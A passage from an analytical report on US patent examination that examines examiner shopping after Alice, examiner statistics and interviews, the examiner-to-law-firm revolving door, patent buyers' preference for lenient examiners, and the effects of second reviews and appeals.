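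So *Alice* gave applicants more reason to avoid the affected technologies and, within them, to get the right examiner. These incentives weakened after January 2019, when the USPTO told examiners to accept a claim that integrates an abstract idea into a practical application. Toole and Pairolero found that, relative to other technologies, eligibility rejections fell by 25 percent by January 2020 and variation between examiners fell by 44 percent in the year after the guidance.

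### What attorneys advised

Patent attorneys openly discussed how to stay out of the business-method units. In late 2017, *IPWatchdog*, a website for patent professionals, published *Changes in Patent Language to Ensure Eligibility Under Alice*, which begins with the remark that "When a rule becomes a target, it ceases to be a good rule." The article explains that a drafter can emphasize the technical side of an invention in the title, the abstract and the first claim, using terms such as "artificial intelligence", "data structures" or "digital processing". It also warns that doing this may obscure what the invention is for.

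IPWatchdog's *Avoid the Patent Pit of Despair* (June 2020) gives a more detailed example, based on a real patent on charging electric vehicles. The author wrote several hypothetical claims for the invention and entered them into a commercial program that predicts which art unit an application will reach. For a detailed claim that included sensors to check whether parts of the charger line up, the most likely destination was a unit that allowed 82 percent of applications. A much shorter claim did nearly as well, though the third most likely destination was now a business-method unit with an allowance rate almost 40 points lower. When the author added a step to the short claim, billing the user's account for the power, the program predicted that the application would go to a business-method unit.

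Adding the billing step narrowed the claim to chargers that also bill the user. A narrower claim is normally easier to get, but here the extra words would have sent it to a stricter group of examiners. An attorney who follows the advice and leaves billing out gets a broader claim and, if the prediction is right, a more lenient group of examiners.

The 40-point gap overstates what the attorney would gain. Business-method units allow fewer applications partly because they receive more inventions that *Alice* excludes. Removing the billing step doesn't give an application the average chance of allowance in its new unit, and the new examiner can still reject it under *Alice*. The program's prediction may also be wrong. The contractors who classify applications consider the whole text and make enough mistakes that even a carefully worded application can end up in the wrong place.

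Commenters on the two articles gave anecdotal and mixed accounts. One practitioner reported that none of their applications had gone to Technology Center 3600 since *Alice*. Another described the chief patent counsel of a major credit card company, who was confident that the company's outside attorneys knew how to avoid the center. The commenter looked up the company's filings and found that the patent office was still classifying them as business methods. Under the 2020 article, a practitioner in chemistry and biotechnology said that colleagues in those fields had dismissed the importance of the art unit as "nonsense". Their view is plausible, since a new drug compound is hard to describe as anything else. One commenter drafted applications with a particular classification in mind and thought that examiners appreciated receiving inventions they understood. Steering can therefore help an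 application reach a suitable examiner as well as a lenient one.

### What applicants did

Advice to reword applications shows that attorneys saw a benefit in it, but not how many of them did it or whether it worked. We can't learn this from Toole and Pairolero's results either, because they excluded applications filed after *Alice*. Applicants might have redrafted those applications, which would have made it hard to isolate examiners' behavior.

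The 2017 IPWatchdog article reports that in patents issued between 2010 and 2014, the first independent claim (one that doesn't refer to another claim) averaged around 250 words. Its length grew by about 8.5 percent from 2015 to 2016 and by 16 percent from 2016 to 2017. The number of different words in it also grew, so the added length was not just repetition. But these patents had passed examination, and examiners may have demanded the extra detail. Longer claims are also a response to the *Alice* test itself and would make sense in any art unit. In a small sample, the article also found more use of "artificial intelligence" in titles, abstracts and first claims. Interest in the technology was growing quickly in those years, so the term would probably have become more common without any steering.

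Kesan and Wang (2020), in *Eligible Subject Matter at the Patent Office*, come closer to measuring how applicants responded. They collected 4.48 million office actions from 2012 to 2016 and separated those issued after *Alice* by whether the applicant had filed before or after the decision. Applicants who filed after it could write their applications with the new test in mind. Examiners applied the test to both groups, so a difference between them might show what applicants had learned.

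Kesan and Wang compared each group with applications examined before *Alice*, and used manufacturing devices, where eligibility rejections are very rare, as a control. Their model estimates a coefficient β for the change in an affected technology beyond the change in manufacturing, and e^β is the factor by which the odds of an eligibility rejection changed. For business methods, they found

- β = 1.52 for applications filed before *Alice*, so the odds rose by a factor of about 4.6
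- β = −0.38 for applications filed after it, so the odds fell by about a third

Also, 3.5 percent of office actions on the later applications cited *Alice* in a rejection, compared with 13.9 percent on the earlier ones. Kesan and Wang conclude that the average business-method applicant learned from the decision.

Kesan and Wang's definition of business methods weakens this conclusion, because it covers all of Technology Center 3600, which also examines vehicles, construction and agriculture. By their counts, the finance and e-commerce units issued only 22 percent of the center's office actions. Later applicants in those units did little better than earlier ones. Kesan and Wang estimate that *Alice* multiplied the odds of an eligibility rejection in finance by about 51 for earlier applications and 28 for later ones, and in e-commerce by about 20 for both. The exact multiples are unreliable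 because manufacturing, the comparison group, had so few eligibility rejections, but they show no sign of the reversal seen in the center as a whole.

A change in the mix of applications could explain the difference. If the later group contained fewer applications about finance and e-commerce and more about trucks and buildings, the center's rejection rate would fall even if nobody had learned to write a better application. The mix may have changed because some applicants gave up on patents for business methods, or because some applications were still waiting for an examiner when the data ended, only two and a half years after the decision. Some applicants may also have reworded their applications so that they went to other parts of the office, which is the only one of these causes that would count as steering.

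The numbers of applications are not enough to tell which it was. Technology Center 3600 received 12.4 percent of all applications between January 2012 and the *Alice* decision, 12.7 percent from then until the end of 2016, and 12.4 percent in 2016 alone. This suggests that no large share of applications moved out of the center, but the center is so broad that a shift away from its business-method units could easily be hidden in the total. Kesan and Wang report that monthly filings in those units fell by 58 percent in finance and 79 percent in e-commerce in roughly the year after *Alice*. The 2017 IPWatchdog article repeats an observation that substantially fewer recent filings were landing in class 705. At least part of the falls Kesan and Wang report may come from the way they counted. They note, for their bioinformatics figures, that data based on office actions can undercount recent filings,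 because an application does not appear in such data until an examiner has acted on it. The same problem would affect their business-method figures, especially in the areas where examiners take longest to act.

If applicants did move business methods to other units, some of those applications should have met the same objection there. Kesan and Wang's figures for software fit this. In the computer network units, rejections citing *Alice* made up 3.3 percent of office actions on applications filed before the decision and 5.7 percent on those filed after it. In cryptography and security, the share rose from 2.6 to 5.1 percent. An attorney might well try to send a payment system to these units. But examiners there may also have become more used to citing *Alice* by the time they read the later applications. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare the applications'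 texts to see whether inventions that once went to the business-method units were now arriving in the network and security units under another description.

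## How do applicants and patent buyers use what they know about an examiner?

Once the office has assigned the fishing lure application to an examiner, the examiner's name appears on every letter from the office, so the inventor's attorney can look up how that person treated earlier applications. The attorney can then tailor the claims and arguments to the examiner's known habits. Law firms and patent buyers can also gain from an examiner's decisions. A firm may later offer the examiner a job, and a buyer can wait until the examiner has granted a patent before deciding whether it is worth having.

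### What examiner statistics contain

Several companies sell statistics on individual examiners. A profile in IP Author's *Prosecution Insights* (May 2026) concerns a Procore Technologies application for software that predicts how well a construction project will go. The examiner, who works in a business-method unit, had granted 85 of 375 decided applications, or 23 percent, about 29 points below the technology center's average. The profile also breaks down the examiner's rejections by legal ground and lists other applications the examiner granted. It reports an "interview lift" of 24 points, the difference in grant rate between applications with and without an interview.

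The breakdown of rejections should be more useful for tailoring than the grant rate, which measures only leniency. But the averages in IP Author's profiles, which make this examiner's obviousness rejections look like a quirk, appear to be a default value that nobody measured. About 60 percent of the examiner's rejections are for obviousness, and IP Author puts that at 20 points above average, which implies an average of 40 percent. The profile implies the same average for each of the other three grounds, as do the visible figures in two more profiles, one of them from a different technology center. The four shares in Procore's profile add up to almost 100 percent, so the four averages can't all be 40.

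The forecasts have a problem too. IP Author gives Procore's application a 23 percent chance of a grant, or 47 percent with an interview. The first number is the examiner's overall grant rate, and the second is that rate plus the lift. The same sum appears in a profile where IP Author raises an examiner's 48 percent to 93, and in one where IP Author lowers 74 percent to 65 because that examiner's lift is negative. Adding the whole lift counts part of it twice, because the overall rate already includes applications with interviews. If p₁ is the grant rate with an interview, p₀ the rate without one and w the share of applications that had one, then

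overall rate + lift = p₁ + w(p₁ − p₀)

The forecast is therefore off by w times the lift. If half of the second examiner's applications had an interview, the grant rate with one would be about 70 percent, far below the forecast of 93 percent. *The Examiner Interview Index*, a paper on using interview statistics to plan an attorney's next step, gives a similar example from another service, PatentAdvisor, which showed a 71.3 percent allowance rate with interviews for an examiner whose actual rate was 62.1 percent.

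The list of applications the examiner has granted may be more useful than any of these percentages for tailoring an application to that examiner. An attorney can read the accepted claims, find the amendment that ended each dispute and write a similar one. A language model with the same files could draft the amendment and predict the examiner's objections. IP Author's profiles contain statistics and past cases, but they don't include a simulated examiner of this kind. The vendor's page shows that such products exist, but it isn't evidence that customers get more patents.

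### Amend, call, appeal or give up

How the attorney responds to a rejection depends partly on cost. Tu (2021), in *Patent Examination and Examiner Interviews*, puts the average cost of a response at about $3,000. If another round costs c and has a probability p of producing a patent worth V, it is worth paying for when

p × V > c

If a strict examiner gives an application a 10 percent chance, the patent would have to be worth more than $30,000 to justify pursuing the claim. With a lenient examiner and a 40 percent chance, it would only have to be worth more than $7,500. These probabilities are invented, but they show how an inventor with little money might abandon a claim before one examiner but pursue it before another. An attorney who uses the statistics this way is responding to the examiner's leniency.

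The choice between amending and appealing depends more on the examiner's particular habits. Suppose the lure's examiner rejects claims that describe a part by what it does, but has often accepted them once the applicant named the part. The attorney can then replace "a device for returning the weight" with "a spring" and expect a grant. If the examiner's objection has little basis in the law, an appeal may be better, because the people who decide it may not share the examiner's habit.

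An applicant may need to predict how an examiner will decide a single issue. Procore's examiner, for example, accepted that the prior art did not defeat the claims and rejected them only as an abstract idea. Procore's side spoke to the examiner by phone in January 2026 and filed amended claims five days later. The examiner issued a final rejection in March, and by May Procore had asked for another interview. At that point the attorney needed to know what this examiner would accept as more than an abstract idea, which can't be inferred from an overall grant rate.

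### Do interviews lead to more grants?

An interview is the most direct way to find out what an examiner wants. Tu compares two biomedical applications that went to the same examiner and met similar rejections. One applicant argued in writing and needed four office actions and 757 days to get a patent. The other asked for an interview after the first rejection, adopted the claim wording the examiner suggested, and received an allowance after one office action and 269 days. The inventions differed, so the comparison only illustrates how an applicant can tailor claims to an examiner.

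Tu also collected 1,008,989 patents and 146,851 abandoned applications that had at least one interview between 2007 and June 2020. The patents averaged 2.0 office actions, compared with 3.6 for the same examiners overall. The abandoned applications averaged 2.5, compared with 5.9. Tu concludes that interviews dramatically shorten the process.

That conclusion may rest on an unfair comparison. Tu describes the overall figure of 3.6 as the number of actions an examiner takes to reach a grant. But an earlier article by Tu calls the measure "Office Actions per Grant", which suggests dividing all of an examiner's actions, including those on failed applications, by the number of grants. An examiner who wrote two actions on every application and granted half of them would then score four per grant. If Tu calculated both overall figures this way, they can be combined:

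actions per application = 1 / (1/3.6 + 1/5.9) ≈ 2.2

They also imply a grant rate of about 62 percent. Both results are realistic, but an average of 5.9 actions before an applicant gives up seems very high. An average of 2.2 is close to the 2.0 and 2.5 for applications with interviews, so most of the apparent reduction in actions may come from how Tu calculated the comparison. There is no reduction for interviews that applicants requested on the official form. The same calculation gives about 2.6 actions per application, while applications with such interviews took 2.8 if they succeeded and 3.8 if they failed.

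It is also unclear whether interviews raise the chance of a grant. Tu found that applications with interviews did not have a disproportionately higher allowance rate than the same examiners' applications overall. Juristat, which sells examiner statistics, reports in *Examiners Who Love (and Hate) to Interview (2021)* that 92 percent of examiners are more likely to allow an application after an interview.

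Neither result isolates the effect of the interview itself. An applicant who is about to give up has little reason to pay for an interview, so the group without interviews includes many applications that were about to be abandoned. Examiners usually request an interview only when they have an amendment in mind that would end the case. Both patterns make interviews look more effective than they are. Attorneys may also save interviews for applications that are already in trouble, which would make interviews look less effective. A fair test would have to offer interviews at random.

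Interview statistics may become more misleading under the limits on interview time that the USPTO introduced for fiscal 2026. One examiner told the law firm Buchalter (2026) that examiners now grant interview requests more selectively, and that most avoid initiating one unless the application is close to allowance. If this is common, the published lifts will grow because applications with interviews will succeed more often even when the interview changes nothing.

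Interviews also make tailoring hard to study. Tu notes that the written summary of an interview seldom records in detail what the applicant and examiner said about individual claims. This suits the applicant, because it leaves less on record that a court could later use against the patent's owner. A researcher reading the file can see that a claim changed, but often cannot tell whether the applicant corrected a real defect or satisfied the examiner's personal preference.

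### Pressure and deadlines

Interviews may help applicants partly by putting pressure on the examiner. Tu suggests that an applicant who flies an inventor in from abroad shows the examiner that the application matters and that the applicant will not drop it. Later rounds earn the examiner fewer counts, so allowing the claims may be the easiest way to finish the case. Tu reports that one firm brought a former director of the patent office to interviews on its most important cases, and that examiners allowed most of them soon afterward. The account comes from a former director, and the applications may have been strong anyway. Such tactics exploit the quota system or an examiner's respect for rank, and could work on many examiners who have no unusual habits.

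Applicants might also take advantage of quota deadlines. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, describe this approval as mostly a formality. Examiners can wait until the end of a reporting period and then submit more cases than the supervisor has time to read. An attorney who knew the calendar might try to get a reply to the examiner just before then. This would exploit the timing of the decision, since the same examiner might decide differently a week later. But Tabakovic and Wollmann do not measure whether grants become more likely near a deadline, so the tactic may not work.

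### Examiners who later join a law firm

Tabakovic and Wollmann mainly study a conflict of interest. Law firms write most patent applications, and they like to recruit former examiners. After about two years at the patent office, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, including incentive pay, while a new patent attorney can earn as much as $160,000. An examiner who hopes to make this move has a reason not to annoy the firms whose applications they review.

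The examiner can easily see which law firm represents the applicant. The cover sheet of an office action names the examiner and the law firm but not the client. For example, when an examiner rejected Google's 1998 application for its PageRank search algorithm, the cover sheet listed Harrity & Snyder of Fairfax, Virginia.

Tabakovic and Wollmann matched about a million applications to lists of registered patent practitioners, which showed where examiners went after leaving the office. Examiners who became practitioners had handled about 7 percent of the applications. In simplified form, the model for whether an examiner grants a firm's application is

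grant = examiner effect + firm effect + year effect + β × (1 if the firm later hired this examiner, otherwise 0)

The examiner and firm effects remove the examiner's general leniency and the firm's general success. Suppose an examiner grants 60 percent of applications, and a firm's grant rate is usually 3 points higher than other firms'. We would expect the examiner to grant about 63 percent of that firm's applications. If the examiner grants 71 percent of them and later joins the firm, the extra 8 points count toward β.

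In the first version of the study, *Effects of Regulatory Capture* (2017), examiners granted 13 to 16 percent more patents to firms that later hired them than to firms that did not. The July 2024 revision estimates the difference at 12.6 to 17.6 percent, or 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The smallest estimate comes from the model with both examiner and firm effects. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 14 percentage points, so the existence of the difference is much clearer than its size.

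### Favoritism or familiarity?

Repeated dealings could produce the same pattern without any conflict of interest. An attorney who often deals with one examiner may learn to write claims that this examiner accepts. The examiner may come to respect the attorney's firm and apply for a job there. The firm would then get more grants because it tailored its claims, and the job would result from the same relationship. The examiner and firm effects do not rule this out, because the relationship is specific to one examiner and one firm.

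To separate career motives from such explanations, Tabakovic and Wollmann looked at firms where examiners might have wanted to work. An examiner who hopes to move to Chicago does not know which firm there will have an opening, so has reason to please several. Excluding the firms that hired the examiner, grant rates were 5.0 percentage points higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the examiner's future employer and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city.

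Examiners favored their future employers by an average of 7.4 points in years when private employers added few jobs, and by 16 points in years of strong job growth. If this favoritism came from familiarity between attorneys and examiners, there would be no obvious reason for it to be twice as large when firms are hiring.

Another test used the location of examiners' universities, since graduates often want to work near where they studied. Tabakovic and Wollmann found that examiners who later became practitioners granted more patents to firms near their universities, and found no such pattern among those who stayed. This test deserves less weight than the other two until someone explains its number of observations. It is supposed to cover only examiners who became practitioners, but the published table lists 952,162 observations for it, far more than 7 percent of a million. Otherwise it would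 be good evidence, because the examiners chose their universities before they read any applications.

The tests on location and hiring still make a career motive more likely than familiarity alone. Neither requires a secret agreement, since an examiner might give a possible employer the benefit of the doubt without any encouragement from the firm. The result also shouldn't be extended to every regulator. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) lists the patent study as consistent with regulatory capture, in which an agency serves those it regulates, but adds that findings on such moves differ from agency to agency. Tabakovic and Wollmann themselves mention research in which law firms defending clients against the US Securities and Exchange Commission hired its harsher prosecutors.

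### Were the favored patents weaker?

If examiners are more lenient toward a favored firm, some of its patents should cover weaker inventions. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured quality by later citations. In their revised study, patents that examiners granted to their future employers received about 19 to 24 percent fewer citations than other patents, after controls for the firm, the technology and the examiner's experience. They report this range as 21 to 27 percent because they treat logarithmic differences as percentages. Their 2017 version reported 18 to 21 percent.

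Citations are an uncertain measure of quality. Cockburn and colleagues found that courts were less likely to uphold an examiner's patents when those patents drew more citations than usual. A patent might also draw few citations because its claims are narrow and later inventors can ignore it, but the favored firms seem to have kept broader claims. Examination added an average of 65 words to the shortest independent claim, but 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the firm later hired the examiner. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that errors in the claims data could affect this result. If it is right, weaker inventions explain the missing citations better than narrower claims do.

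A ban on such career moves could still cause the office to lose some of its better examiners, or fail to recruit them. Across all firms, patents granted by examiners who later became practitioners received 6 to 9 percent more citations than patents granted by their colleagues.

### Who buys lenient examiners' patents?

Patent buyers act after the examiner's work is done. Patent assertion entities are companies that buy patents and make money by demanding license fees or suing, without making products. They bought about 1 percent of the patents in Feng and Jaravel's data, while ordinary companies bought about 20 percent.

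Feng and Jaravel asked whether the buyers preferred particular examiners. They measured strictness by how many words an examiner's applicants added to each claim, and leniency by the examiner's grant rate. The table gives their estimates for information technology, where assertion firms are most active. Each figure is the change in an outcome, relative to its average, when an examiner is one standard deviation stricter or more lenient than colleagues in the same art unit and year.

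| Outcome | Examiner has applicants add more words | Examiner grants more often |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assertion firm buys the patent | −13.9% | +11.4% |
| Ordinary company buys the patent | +0.7% | +2.2% |
| Assertion firm sues over the patent | −40.5% | +56.7% |
| Ordinary company sues over the patent | −13.8% | +24% |
| Owner asks the office to reissue the patent | −24% | +27% |
| Outsider asks the office to review the patent | −43% | +44% |

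Ordinary buyers hardly respond to either measure. This counts against the view that assertion firms are simply middlemen who make patents easier to sell, because a middleman would have no special reason to prefer lenient examiners. Assertion firms seem to want patents that are useful in a lawsuit. Ordinary companies also sue more often over lenient examiners' patents, so Feng and Jaravel describe assertion firms as litigation specialists who take advantage of a weakness that affects everyone. The preference for lenient examiners also appeared when Feng and Jaravel looked separately at the largest assertion firm, Intellectual Ventures, and at much smaller ones.

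Patent buyers mostly exploit leniency in general, though an examiner's tolerance of vague claims may also contribute. A lenient examiner might allow claims that are broad but clear, or claims so vague that a competitor cannot tell what they cover. Broad, clear claims should be worth more to the original owner. Yet the examiners whose patents attracted assertion firms did not create noticeably more value for owners, judging by share prices, and patents from lenient examiners tended to sell for less at auction. Both results suggest that the claims were vague. The evidence from rejections is mixed. Examiners who objected more often to vague claims issued patents that led to about 12 percent fewer lawsuits by ordinary companies, but their objections had no clear relationship with purchases or lawsuits by assertion firms.

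The table also does not prove that adding words to a claim prevents a lawsuit. Applications are assigned to examiners almost at random, but an examiner who demands more words probably differs from colleagues in other ways too. Feng and Jaravel can therefore estimate the effect of having one examiner instead of another more confidently than the effect of a single habit.

### Are these patents more often invalid?

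Court decisions would be the most natural evidence on validity, but Feng and Jaravel had only 111 usable rulings in this part of their study, too few to show a difference in either direction. They relied mainly on requests to reissue a patent, in which the owner asks the office to correct an error that makes the patent wholly or partly invalid. Owners who want broader claims must apply within two years of the grant, so later requests are more likely to concern real mistakes. These later requests were more strongly related to differences between examiners. They were 57 percent less common when the examiner was one standard deviation higher on added words, and 53 percent more common when the examiner was one standard deviation higher on the grant rate.

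Feng and Jaravel's other measure was inter partes review, in which anyone except the owner can ask the office to reconsider a patent. The USPTO has offered this since 2012, largely as a defense for companies accused of infringement, so more lawsuits should lead to more requests for review even if the patents are no weaker. The office took up about 79 percent of the requests in their data, but they had too few cases to tell whether it did so more often for lenient examiners' patents. Owners preparing to sue also have a reason to look for errors and have them corrected. Part of the difference in both measures may therefore come from litigation. The evidence that lenient examiners issue more invalid patents is reasonable, but weaker than the evidence that people sue over their patents more often.

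### Why random assignment does not stop a buyer

Assigning examiners at random can prevent examiner shopping because applicants have to act before they know who will read the application. But patent buyers act after the examiner has decided, and they can inspect thousands of patents before choosing one.

Suppose an office assigns applications at random to two examiners who grant equal numbers of patents. Five percent of the strict examiner's patents are flawed, and 20 percent of the lenient examiner's, so the average is 12.5 percent. A buyer who specializes in lawsuits reads the patents without looking at the examiners' names. This buyer recognizes useful flaws imperfectly, and buys 8 percent of the flawed patents and 1 percent of the sound ones. The share of flawed patents among the purchases is

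(0.125 × 0.08) / (0.125 × 0.08 + 0.875 × 0.01) ≈ 53%

The buyer's collection has more than four times the average share of flawed patents. The buyer has bought 2.4 percent of the lenient examiner's patents and 1.35 percent of the strict examiner's. A researcher would infer a strong preference for the lenient examiner, although the buyer never knew which examiner was lenient.

Feng and Jaravel's results are consistent with buyers choosing patents this way. When an applicant had also applied to the European Patent Office for the same invention, assertion firms were more likely to buy the US patent if the European office had rejected the application. This held even among patents from the same US examiner, so knowing the examiner's general leniency cannot fully explain the choice. Some buyers may also use examiner statistics to decide which patents to read first, but they could find weak patents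 without those statistics.

Random assignment gives every applicant the same chance of getting a lenient examiner. It does not reduce the number of mistakes lenient examiners make or hide those mistakes from a buyer who can read the finished patents. To make this kind of selection less profitable, the patent office would have to make fewer mistakes or catch them before it issues the patents.

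## Did second reviews, appeals and more examination time reduce the differences?

An office can try to keep lenient examiners' mistakes from becoming patents by having a colleague check each decision, letting a tribunal overrule it, or giving examiners more time. Any of these may change how many patents the office grants without reducing the differences between examiners. If every examiner's grant rate falls by ten points, for example, applicants can still exploit the same gap between the strictest and the most lenient.

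### A second examiner for business methods

In the late 1990s, patents on ways of doing business over the internet alarmed companies and members of Congress. Amazon asserted a patent on "one-click" shopping against its competitors. Chien (2018) recounts in *Comparative Patent Quality* that another patent, on depositing a check by sending the bank an image of it, later led to lawsuits against about a dozen banks and other companies.

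*Administrative Patent Levers* (Orozco, 2012) describes how the patent office responded in March 2000 with special rules for class 705, the business-method class. Examiners had to search a fixed list of databases, including newspapers and trade publications. Whenever an examiner decided to allow an application, a second examiner spent about an hour looking for problems that needed more thought. The office called this the "second pair of eyes" review and had never used it in any other technology.

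The office judged the review by the share of sampled allowances that its quality staff reopened. In class 705 that share fell to zero in fiscal 2001, and the staff reopened one application in fiscal 2002. They were checking a larger sample than usual, which makes the result more impressive. But the office's summary, as Orozco quotes it, gives neither the earlier rate nor the sample size. The second examiners and the quality staff also probably looked for similar errors, so the fall may mean only that the review caught errors the staff would otherwise have caught later.

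A review of allowances can't help an applicant whom the examiner wrongly refused. Meurer (2009), in *Patent Examination Priorities*, illustrates the possible errors with 100 imaginary applications, but warns that the numbers are conjecture. Examiners are too generous with 25, granting either a patent that should have failed or claims that are too broad. They wrongly refuse 16, and allow 3 with narrower claims than the applicant deserved. If these applications had gone through the class 705 review, a second examiner would have seen all 25 overgenerous grants but none of the 16 wrong refusals. An overly strict second examiner would have added to the refusals.

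The review may also do little about the differences between examiners. If an examiner allows a share a of applications, and reviewers let a share r of those allowances stand, then

final grant rate = a × r

Suppose a lenient examiner allows 80 percent of applications and a strict one 40 percent, and reviewers let three-quarters of each examiner's allowances stand. The final rates are then 60 and 30 percent, so the gap narrows from 40 points to 30, but an applicant is still twice as likely to succeed with the lenient examiner. To lower that ratio, reviewers would have to object to a larger share of the lenient examiner's allowances. They might well do so if lenient examiners let through more obvious mistakes, but the office's figures on reopened cases don't show whether they did.

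If each review takes an hour and an examiner works 1,800 hours a year, checking all of the roughly 365,000 patents the office granted in fiscal 2024 would have taken about 200 examiners, or 2 percent of the staff. The extra rounds of argument after a reviewer objects would probably take more time than the reviews themselves. The Federal Trade Commission praised the program and wanted the office to expand it, but Meurer points out that it used time examiners could have spent on the backlog. IPWatchdog's *Alice Experts and the Return of Second Pair of Eyes* (2016) blames the review for much of the backlog's growth to more than a million applications. Class 705 was too small for its reviews alone to have caused that growth, although the office later extended the review to other technologies.

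### Fewer grants, for several possible reasons

According to the blog Patent Planet (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley put the allowance rate for business-method applicants at 16 percent while the review was in force, against an average of 72 percent. He attributed the low rate to the rule that two examiners had to agree to allow an application, while one could reject it. The blog adds that the office had recently ended the review for business methods.

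These figures compare business methods with other technologies, not with business methods before the review, so they don't show how far the allowance rate fell. The review also began at the same time as the mandatory searches, which would have turned up more reasons to reject, and the whole office became stricter from about 2003. The review began in 2000, but IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* dates it to about 2005, and the website's 2016 article dates it to about 2002. Practitioners may have misremembered because they noticed little change until the whole office tightened its standards.

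The law also changed in 2008, when the federal appeals court for patent cases ruled in *Bilski* that a patentable process must involve a particular machine or transform something. Many business-method applications failed this test because attorneys had written them years earlier. Maslar and Mehta (2016) compared examiners' decisions from the four years before and after *Bilski* and found that eligibility rejections of business methods became more likely. Examiners also continued to rely on the machine-or-transformation test more for business methods than for classes such as telecommunications.

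It is also unclear whether fewer grants meant better decisions. Allison and Tiller's *The Business Method Patent Myth* compared most of the internet business-method patents issued through 1999 with patents in general and with patents in 14 technologies. It disputed the common belief that the business-method patents, which the office had granted without a second review, were unusually bad. The National Academy of Sciences replied in 2004 that examiners might still be missing much of the earlier work in this field, because so little of it appears in patents. If so, a patent could look normal by the usual indicators and still cover something that companies had been doing for years.

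### Differences that remained

In 2012, some art units that handled class 705 were still far stricter than others. IPWatchdog's *Is there a Systematic Denial of Due Process at the USPTO?* (2012) listed twenty such units, with allowance rates from 4.5 to 70.2 percent, though only one was above 43.2 percent. It corrected a list IPWatchdog had published that January, which included only ten units, with rates from 4.3 to 43 percent.

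One reader objected that the units received different kinds of inventions. For example, the unit that allowed about 6 percent of its applications specialized in discounts and incentives, while a unit that allowed 42 percent handled voting systems and cryptography. These inventions probably don't deserve patents equally often. The article's author answered that the strictest unit also examined inventions from outside its assigned subclasses.

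Appeals are better evidence that some units were too strict. According to IPWatchdog, the appeal board reversed the strictest unit in 13 of 17 cases, but the most lenient in only 15 of 84. If the strict unit had just received worse applications, the board should have upheld most of its refusals. However, 17 cases is a very small sample, and applicants choose which refusals to appeal. Applicants facing nearly certain refusal might appeal only very strong cases, or they might appeal everything because they have no other way to get a patent.

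These rates show that large differences between units remained twelve years after the second review began. Because they come from a single date and compare units rather than individual examiners, they can't show whether the review increased or reduced the differences.

Practitioners suspected that a similar review returned after *Alice*. In IPWatchdog's 2016 article, JiNan Glasgow of the firm Neopatents says examiners had described an "Alice expert" in every art unit, whose approval they needed to allow an application but not to refuse one. This account is secondhand, and the office had not announced such a system. If the system existed, it did not prevent the increase in variation between examiners that Toole and Pairolero measured after the decision, although the increase might have been larger without it. Having one expert per unit could also make examiners within a unit more alike, while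 the units would still differ as much as their experts did.

### Drafting around class 705

The second review applied to a class, so an applicant could avoid it by keeping an invention out of that class. Orozco reports that Allison and Hunter, in a 2006 study, described applicants doing this through creative drafting. Allison and Hunter also found signs of an unconscious bias within the patent office toward classifying business methods elsewhere, which kept some inventions out of the review without any effort by their owners.

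Orozco gives the example of a Facebook application from December 2008 for software that identifies terms social media users are discussing and links them to topics and to the users' demographic characteristics. Orozco says this is arguably a business method, since an advertiser would want the information, but the office classified it as database technology, and no second examiner had to approve the application. The classification also reasonably describes the software, so the example shows that the boundary was uncertain but doesn't show that Facebook's attorneys exploited it.

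The boundary was too wide in other cases. IPWatchdog's *Second Pair of Eyes Fails Innovation in the US* (2009) complains that the review covered every invention in class 705, whether or not it was a business method. If an application for an ordinary technical invention happened to mention payments, the applicant had a legitimate reason to word it to avoid the class.

IPWatchdog's January 2012 article openly suggests that an applicant stuck in a strict unit immediately file a new application that describes the invention slightly differently, in the hope of reaching another unit. Its example of a lucky assignment is a patent on analyzing commuting routes, which looks like a business method but went to a unit that allowed 84 percent of applications. The office granted it within a few months, while the average patent in the strictest business-method unit took more than seven years.

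Neither Orozco nor IPWatchdog compares how often applicants avoided class 705 before and after March 2000. The review probably gave applicants more reason to avoid the class, because it made patents harder to get there than elsewhere. Attorneys had the same incentive after *Alice*, when they tried to steer applications away from business-method units. A check that depends on an application's classification can reduce grants while increasing exploitation.

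### Do appeals make examiners more alike?

Appeals can correct examiners who are too strict, which the second review could not do. A panel of at least three judges from the Patent Trial and Appeal Board reviews a refusal, and if the panel reverses it, the examiner normally has to grant the patent. The board also hears challenges to granted patents, such as inter partes reviews, so it can correct mistaken grants too.

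In theory, appeals and challenges should make examiners' decisions more alike. A strict examiner who keeps losing appeals should become more generous, and a lenient one whose patents are often challenged should become more careful. Frakes and Wasserman tested this in *Patent Trial and Appeal Board's Consistency-Enhancing Function* (2019), using 3.9 million applications filed since March 2001 and decided by May 2017. They ranked examiners by grant rate after adjusting for technology, experience, pay grade and other factors.

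The board tended to reverse stricter examiners more often. Examiners in the strictest quarter were 29 percentage points more likely than those in the most lenient quarter to have a refusal reversed at some point in their careers. This is partly because examiners who refuse more applications give applicants more refusals to appeal. But the pattern also held among applications that had received a final rejection. The board reversed about 1.3 percent of these overall, and the share was 0.8 percentage points higher for the strictest quarter than for the most lenient.

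Examiners in the most lenient quarter were 19 percentage points more likely than those in the strictest quarter to have issued a patent that someone later challenged. Nearly all of this difference may come from lenient examiners issuing more patents. Only about one patent in 2,900 drew a challenge, and the difference in challenge rates per patent was tiny and only weakly significant.

Frakes and Wasserman tracked each examiner's grant rate before and after the first reversal of one of the examiner's refusals. The rate rose by close to 2 percentage points after the reversal, but it seemed to have been rising already, which suggested that something else was responsible. When they measured from the day the applicant filed the first appeal, the earlier rise disappeared and the increase began at about that day. One explanation is that the appeal itself makes an examiner reconsider, because the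 examiner has to discuss the refusal with a supervisor and another experienced colleague, then defend it in writing.

Challenges to granted patents had a weaker effect. Two years after the first challenge to a patent an examiner had granted, the examiner's grant rate had fallen by about 0.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. After a little more than three years, it had fallen by about 1.5 points, which was statistically significant. Frakes and Wasserman knew only when someone filed a challenge, not whether it succeeded, so their data don't establish their conclusion that invalidations lower grant rates. The effect was probably weak partly because examiners take no part in the challenge and the office does not send them the board's decision.

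Frakes and Wasserman conclude that the board has a unifying effect. But they infer this from who faces reversals and how those examiners respond, without measuring whether grant rates became less spread out. Their own numbers suggest that the effect is small. Many lenient examiners also have refusals reversed, and if they respond as strict examiners do, they move further above the average. The gap narrows only because strict examiners are more likely to have the experience. If both groups respond equally, the gap between the strictest and most lenient quarters shrinks by about

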